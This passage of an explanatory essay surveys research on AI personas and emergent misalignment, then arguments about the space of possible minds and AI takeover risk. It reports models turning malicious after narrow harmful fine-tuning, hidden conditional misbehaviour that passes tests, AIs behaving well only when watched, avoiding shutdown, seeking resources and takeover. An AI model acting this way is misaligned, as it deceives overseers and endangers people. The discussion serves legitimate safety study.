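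Other evidence comes from the models' internal activity, where researchers can identify patterns, called features, that correspond to traits such as sarcasm. A feature that is active when the model reads about sarcastic people also makes the Assistant sarcastic when researchers strengthen it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns extracted early in training can still steer the finished model. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), researchers can detect emotion in a model's internal activity as accurately before assistant training as after it. None of this means that a model feels anything, since a novelist can also represent a character's emotions without feeling them.

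Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. A small share of features appears only in later training, and they expect that much more of that training could produce goals that belong to no persona. Models also make mistakes no educated person would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare this to an author writing a clever character badly. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained this way. In *Anthropomorphizing AI?*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen quotes the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who finds it useful to picture "guys living in computers" but considers persona selection "far less clean" than many people had thought earlier in 2026.

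### From bad advice to a bad character

The persona account explains emergent misalignment well. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered and named this effect in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

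In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with one set of correct answers and two sets of wrong ones. They tested the resulting models on 44 prompts, most unrelated to the training. Only the models trained on wrong answers began to misbehave. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

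Wang and colleagues then searched 2.1 million features for the cause and narrowed them down to ten. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. About 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in other models and found stories about villains and domination.

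Even so, such models usually give acceptable answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

A model trained on human stories already has the engine that the captain's ship lacked in Yudkowsky's story. A few thousand bad answers are too few to teach the model villainy from nothing, but they can select a villain it learned from those stories. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child, who becomes a bully if praised for bullying but an actor if praised for playing a bully in the school play. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious.

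Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy and two others often hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. They also trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Both kinds of model passed the usual tests but failed when the prompt resembled the bad part of their training.

| Training mix and model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the bad examples |
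|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% ("bored on a fishing trip") |
| 20% insecure code, GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% (answer as a Python string) |
| 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% (answer as a Python string) |

These results show that training accidentally gives language models kindness that depends on circumstances, much as a mutation produced the Siamese cat's coat, while developers struggle to produce kindness that holds everywhere. Yudkowsky had expected the conditional kind to be harder to build than plain kindness.

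The villainous character that a model seems to adopt after harmful training is not always consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave models trained on harmful data descriptions of a good AI and a bad one and asked which they resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the bad AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the good one. Yet when researchers asked the model trained on bad legal advice each test question ten times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of the questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, some of the bad behaviour comes from that damage rather than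 from a single villainous character.

### Proposals to raise an AI

Alison Gopnik, who argued against simulation theory in the debate over how people predict minds, thinks AI researchers should learn from caregivers. *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* points out that people have always had to produce independent, intelligent beings who share their values. Yudkowsky's objection applies here, because caregivers have only ever done this with human children, and Gopnik does not explain where an AI would get what children bring to their upbringing. She also wants the AI to be able to revise or reject its parents' values. Parents can accept that in a teenager, but it is much riskier in a machine more powerful than they are.

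In his book *Raising AI*, the computer scientist De Kai tells ordinary readers that they are AI's parents, because AI copies people as children copy their families. He urges them to engage with varied material in order to bring up the algorithms behind their news feeds. A review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, replies that children also copy classmates and neighbours. Being a parent means taking responsibility for a child and controlling its early surroundings, which AI companies can do and users can't. The reviewer compares the engineers who train a model to parents, and the scientists who design learning algorithms to evolution. The second comparison would have suited Yudkowsky, who wanted people to pay attention to whatever builds the machinery.

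The most concrete plan, meant for AI companies, comes from Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025). *From Model Training to Model Raising* proposes rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single "I". A model would encounter *Moby Dick* in a passage beginning "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", and learn about kindness in a conversation with a grandfather. Lessons would progress from simple to difficult, with values included from the start of training. Unlike Gopnik, they have an answer to Yudkowsky's detached lever objection, because in their plan the upbringing also builds the mind.

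Some of the same researchers then tested part of the plan in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents used to train a small model. In moral dilemmas not covered in training, the model favoured the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model with ordinary training. Reflections added only at the end of training made no difference to these choices. In a smaller version of the experiment, third-person reflections did little to make the model follow its written principles, which supports the emphasis on an "I". But the benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when later training used text in the same style. The researchers also measured how probable the model made each option, because models this small often hedge when they answer freely.

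Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, got a large effect without first-person text. They added documents about well-behaved AIs, including stories and mock news reports, which made up about 1% of the training text. The share of misaligned choices on their test fell from 45% to 9%, and fell almost as far on topics the documents did not cover. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that adding the material in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. It is therefore unclear whether models have anything like formative early years.

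Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, has defended the 2008 argument against newer versions of the parenting idea. When Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, urged alignment researchers to be good parents, Byrnes replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. In his view, children play with one another because their brains give them a drive to play. A system trained only to predict speech would say "I'm hungry" when people would say it, and would learn to ignore any hunger signal it had.

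In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines programmers writing two such drives into a brain-like AI's reward function, the code that determines what it finds rewarding. "Sympathy Reward" would make the AI pleased when its friends are happy, and "Approval Reward" when they think well of it. He would leave out the drives that make humans enjoy picking fights and seeing their enemies suffer. This follows Yudkowsky's advice to start with the machinery, but it relies on an account of the brain that Byrnes himself calls a sketch. He also worries that sympathy alone might lead an AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, and that human honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence would not face.

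### Playing a kind character

Yudkowsky can accept most of the evidence about personas and still deny that anyone has raised a kind AI. A model can play a kind character without being motivated by kindness, just as a sober actor can play a drunk. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argued that predicting what people write is harder than being a person, so it would be surprising if a system that learned to do it thought like a person. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, mostly agreed but thought this left open an important question, which was whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say or by making that prediction. In the second case, the humanlike character would be doing much of the model's useful thinking.

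Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on the same question. At one end, the model is an alien actor that has its own aims and could stop playing its part. At the other, it is more like a computer's operating system, and only the characters running on it have aims. Nate Soares leans towards the first view. When he was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking why helpful chatbots should not give people hope, he answered with the 2025 book's analogy with human evolution.

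In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variations, the version without assistant training usually gave the two about equal odds. So the Assistant's preferences affected text the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This counts against the idea that the finished model is only a neutral predictor, but it could mean either that the model itself has acquired these preferences or that the Assistant's character influences everything the model writes.

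Lapses may be more informative than good behaviour. If a hidden motive controlled a model, its lapses in very different situations should serve the same end, and should be more common when they advance that end and nobody seems to be watching. If the model only has a stock of characters, it should lapse when the text suggests a different character, whether or not it gains anything. The poisoned recipes fit the second pattern, since a model gains nothing by lapsing when fishing is mentioned. However, researchers had damaged those models on purpose, and a capable system with a hidden motive would have reason to behave well in tests.

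Researchers could also suppress the features of the kind character in a model that is pursuing a long task. If those features supply the motive, the model should drift into other characters or lose track of the task. If it instead kept working steadily towards some other goal, it would have a source of motives outside the character. Asking the model about its motives is less useful, since the damaged models described themselves as good. Even a clear result would not settle whether safe motives have to be humanlike, a question the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has addressed.

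## From the range of possible minds to the danger of AI

If humanlike motives were the only safe ones, it would matter how rare they are. Yudkowsky discussed the range of possible minds in the first of the four posts, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. When people asked him what AIs would be like, he called it a trick question because it assumes that AIs resemble one another. Humans resemble one another because they share a brain design. He compared the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

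### The map and the trillion bits

Yudkowsky imagines a map on which all humans fit into one tiny dot. Transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still recognisably people, lie around the dot. Posthuman minds, which are whatever a transhuman might grow into, lie around those. The rest of the map holds minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The whole map sits within the larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection is in that space but outside the map, because it designs complicated things without being a mind.

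A reader complained that Yudkowsky had not said what makes something a mind. Yudkowsky seemed unsure whether AIXI, a theoretical AI with unlimited computing power, qualified. He called it "awfully stupid" because, he said, it could not recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked for a proof and warned that such systems often don't behave as people expect. The warning was fair, since Yudkowsky was criticising other people's intuitions about strange minds.

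Yudkowsky then considers only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, enough to store a language model with about 62 billion adjustable numbers. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^1,000,000,000,000 combinations, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that all these minds do something has that many chances to be false, since one exception refutes it, and a claim that at least one does something has as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should resist saying that all minds do a thing, or that none do.

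Most of the combinations would be noise, and many others would be the same mind with trivial differences. Logic also guarantees some claims about every mind. For example, no computer program can work out for every other program whether it will ever stop. Yudkowsky allows for this by speaking only of logically consistent properties, and with that limit the argument is convincing. It is a good answer to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, or must be cruel.

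His biological illustration is weaker. He notes that ATP synthase, a rotating enzyme that makes fuel for cells, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. One reader, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of minds is very large but thought the enzyme proved nothing. It is a building block, like a Lego brick, and the same bricks can make very different things. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, sharing the word "the" would make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than two works of literature from different countries are like each other. Another reader replied that evolution locks working parts in place once other parts depend on them, whereas AI designers can start afresh. That explains why living things share parts, but it doesn't answer Goetz's point that shared parts are little evidence that the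 wholes are similar. Things without shared parts can also behave alike, as when two chess programs with no code in common choose the same moves.

### From possible minds to probable ones

Suppose there are only sixteen possible designs for a mind, and one of them is humanlike. An engineer who picks at random will get the humanlike one 1 time in 16. If the engineer instead uses a training method that produces it 9 times in 10, the next mind will probably be humanlike, even though the other fifteen designs are still counterexamples to the claim that every possible mind is humanlike. Adding a million designs that the method never produces would make a random pick very unlikely to be humanlike, but the method would still produce the humanlike design 9 times in 10. A different training method might never produce the humanlike design.

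So we can't infer what engineers will build from the size of the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise in the post, and he advises readers to ask what a particular mind will do because of how it works. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he warns about a similar leap, which he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Someone commits it by reasoning that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them the size of cities, without explaining why it would want to.

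In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued that workable training methods can produce only a small part of the range of possible minds. He said that few ways of learning produce powerful minds. Engineers who only wanted good language systems arrived at a method that Pope thinks resembles the brain's, which is mostly prediction with a little learning from reward. He added that few bodies of data are large enough to train such minds, and that most of what developers use is human writing. Pope also objected to picturing the range of minds as a sphere with humans in one small part, because real data with many dimensions usually lie along thin, tangled strands with nothing between them. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers while letting them vary in only 40 directions.

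Pope gives good reasons not to treat the map of possible minds as showing how likely each kind is. But minds from a small region of the map need not be close to humans, at least in their motives. Cats and people, for example, learn in similar ways but want different things. Pope's strongest point is the one about human writing, and the evidence that language models act like human characters supports it. It applies less to a system that learns mainly from rewards for finishing tasks, because less of that system's training data comes from people.

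### How the idea entered the case for AI risk

Yudkowsky first used the argument largely to reassure people. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length plan from 2001, he wrote that someone who punches an AI in the nose should not expect it to punch back by instinct, because evolution gave humans the machinery for retaliation. He dismissed fears of a resentful machine uprising for the same reason. But he also warned that an AI might turn the solar system into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem, so he already saw that a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone.

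By his 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky was using the argument mainly as a warning. The chapter has an earlier version of the map, in which humans occupy a tiny circle within the small circle of biological life. It also contains his best-known line about AI, that an AI neither hates nor loves people but can use their atoms for something else. An AI without an instinct for revenge would also have no instinct for mercy.

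The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted this picture in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, different as they seem, are very similar when compared with the full range of possible minds. He added two claims that have become central to the field. One is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The other is that AIs with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

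Bostrom also argued from what is possible to what is probable. He thought it would be much easier to program an AI to calculate the digits of pi than to program it with human values, so without special effort the first superintelligence might well have a simple goal like that. An argument about probability needs to consider how AIs are built, and his does, but it assumes that people will write the goal. Language models pick up human concepts from text, and nobody knows how to give one a single simple aim. Bostrom had allowed for something like this when he said that people could predict an AI's motives if it inherited them from a human template, though he was thinking of a detailed copy of a brain.

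### The opposite mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the warning about anthropomorphism, with the example of the pulp covers, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also describe the opposite error, "mechanomorphism", which is thinking of AI as a mere machine. Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because machines lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the next one in 1997.

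Deep Blue had no intuition and no passion for chess. It found good moves by examining enormous numbers of positions. Its designers put the rate at 100 to 200 million a second, at most a tenth of the two billion given in the supplement. Kasparov had expected a machine to play like a human, but without the inspired moves. Yudkowsky and Soares call this anthropomorphism with an extra step, since it assumes that a mind must work like a human's to work at all. They find both this error and ordinary anthropomorphism in *The Matrix*, where the machines supposedly have no feelings and yet are disgusted by human emotion.

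They use the two labels to reject bad arguments for their own conclusion. They consider it too human to imagine a superintelligence destroying humanity in revenge for unpaid work. The idea that it would carry out an order without realizing that people wanted something else is too mechanical, because a superintelligence would know what they wanted. They worry that it wouldn't care. However, avoiding both errors isn't enough to predict what an AI will do, and a prediction isn't wrong just because it sounds human or mechanical. For example, expecting a language model to be rude after a rude prompt is a humanlike prediction, and often a good one.

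### From unlike us to dangerous

The supplement predicts that a superintelligence will probably be indifferent to people and kill them as a side effect or as a step towards its own ends. Its indifference does not follow from its difference from humans alone, because a mind could lack disgust, resentment and humour and still want people to do well. The prediction also depends on the claim that training usually fails to make an AI care about people, even when developers are trying to do so.

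Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, summarizes the book's argument that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards, and that the world that would best satisfy them contains almost nothing people value. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people use condoms. Carlsmith replies that selection could not aim human motives directly at passing on genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. He says AIs, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will shape their motives.

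The next step is from indifference to danger. A pocket calculator is indifferent to people and harms nobody. An indifferent AI is a threat to humanity only if several other things are true:

- It pursues outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for gaining power to pay off.
- Its wish for those outcomes outweighs any rules it follows and any fear of failing.
- It has a realistic way to take over.
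- People are in its way, or it has a use for what they need to live.

On the first condition, the book argues that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more. If each preference independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, an AI with fifty preferences would have a 92% chance of at least one, but an AI with three would have only a 14% chance. The argument therefore depends on the AI having many separate drives, and Carlsmith finds no strong case for that in the book. He also points out that wanting more is not enough to motivate a takeover, just as most people would like more money but don't rob banks. In his view, the book answers this by assuming that a superintelligence could take over with almost no effort or risk, which is more plausible for a vastly superior AI than for the first ones with any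 chance of succeeding.

Carlsmith notes that an AI with perfect human values and long-term goals would also have reason to take over, because it could do more good in charge. Alien motives affect what happens after a takeover much more than whether an AI attempts one.

### Is the fear itself anthropomorphic?

Critics have turned Yudkowsky's warning about anthropomorphism against people who fear AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a Davos audience that evolution shows "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He added that the last four years had shown that AIs can acquire the will to survive, and that they had already learned how to lie. The writer concluded that people fear a machine that wants something rather than one that knows a lot.

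Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, had already argued that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, being smart is not the same as wanting something, and tyrants are products of natural selection in one species of primate. He found it telling that few people predicting AI's future imagined it developing along female lines, able to solve problems but not wanting to dominate. He also expected slow progress to leave plenty of time for safeguards, which was a poor forecast.

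Pinker's main point is close to Bostrom's first claim, that intelligence and goals can vary separately, and to Yudkowsky's reassurance in 2001. It works well against Harari and against the idea of vengeful robots, which the supplement also rejects, but less well against the argument from useful means. In a 2008 comment under *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI maximising paperclips and another maximising cheesecake would both want to survive and capture all the resources in the universe, though they would share no values and each would prefer the other dead. Neither needs a drive to dominate, because resources are useful for making almost anything.

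Yudkowsky had just warned against broad claims about minds, and this is one, but it covers only minds that maximise something. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for simplified environments, where most possible goals make it best to keep one's options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals with this property isn't the probability that a trained AI will have one of them.

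Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether AIs need final goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he noted that the rational-agent model used in most studies of superintelligence began as an idealised human decision maker. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), he argues that evolution made survival basic to every animal because animals that died early left no descendants. AI developers instead select settings that perform tasks well, which he compares to breeding dogs or cattle, and a system doesn't have to preserve itself for its settings to spread. He also notes that Bostrom's claim about intermediate goals applies only to systems that act on final goals, a condition many people omit when they repeat the claim.

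Drexler does not think that this makes AI safe. He worries about systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media does, and he accepts that a language model can learn from human text to seek power or survival. That also weakens Pinker's argument, since a system trained on human writing may learn to act like an alpha male. Drexler thinks such learned patterns are easier to change than an animal's basic drives. For large projects, he suggests having some AIs draft plans, people choose among them, and other AIs carry out limited tasks.

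Soares answered Drexler that dividing an AI into separate services would either lose what makes it intelligent or leave one service intelligent enough to be dangerous. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), he argued that a system can't finish a long project unless it keeps finding ways around unexpected obstacles, and that this is all he means by wanting. Drexler could accept this, because his systems also work persistently on tasks that people set. They disagree about whether that persistence stays within the task, or whether a system told to stop might treat the person as another obstacle.

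### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs will have alien motives, but he denies that this alone dooms humanity. He counts motives as humanlike if they are built from human concepts, so even an AI that maximised paperclips as people understand them would have humanlike motives. He accepts that developers would need to get an AI's values exactly right if they meant to let it run the future without correction. He thinks they should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. It would have to do this only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and it could behave oddly even in those as long as it did nothing catastrophic.

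He compares this to software that recognises cats. Such programs work differently from human vision, and tiny changes to a picture that would not fool a person can fool them, yet they classify most new photographs correctly. He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people also differ over strange hypothetical cases, which is seldom a reason to distrust either of them. He argues that a slightly wrong idea of honesty does less harm when an AI uses it to rule out actions than when the AI tries to make the world as honest as possible. Similarly, a program can recognise cats without being able to draw the most catlike picture possible.

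There is a good reply to this, much of which Carlsmith raises himself. Ordinary photographs are not chosen to fool the program. An AI that has to make as much money as possible over ten years without lying has a reason to search for actions that deceive people but don't quite count as lies, and a more capable AI will search better. Researchers who search for misleading pictures find them even for programs that do well on ordinary ones, so a good record in ordinary cases is weak evidence about an AI that is looking for exceptions to its own rules. The problem would remain even if the AI had a perfectly human idea of honesty.

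One commenter on the essay expected such rules to stay shallow, because training mostly rewards results. The commenter preferred that the AI's main goal be to keep humans in control, so that nothing in it would push against the rules. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, defended a similar idea in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He wants an AI that has no views about how the world should be and does not mind if people shut it down or change it.

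Carlsmith would also limit what an AI can do, so that its rules have fewer exceptions to cover, and test each AI at the level of ability it will have when people use it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options. That is a serious problem for superintelligence, but less of one for the earlier systems that Carlsmith mainly has in mind. He hopes these systems will do enough alignment research to give people a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence, because he finds the prospect of relying on a superintelligence with alien motives extremely frightening. Another commenter pointed out that a careful developer would still have to worry about a careless one.
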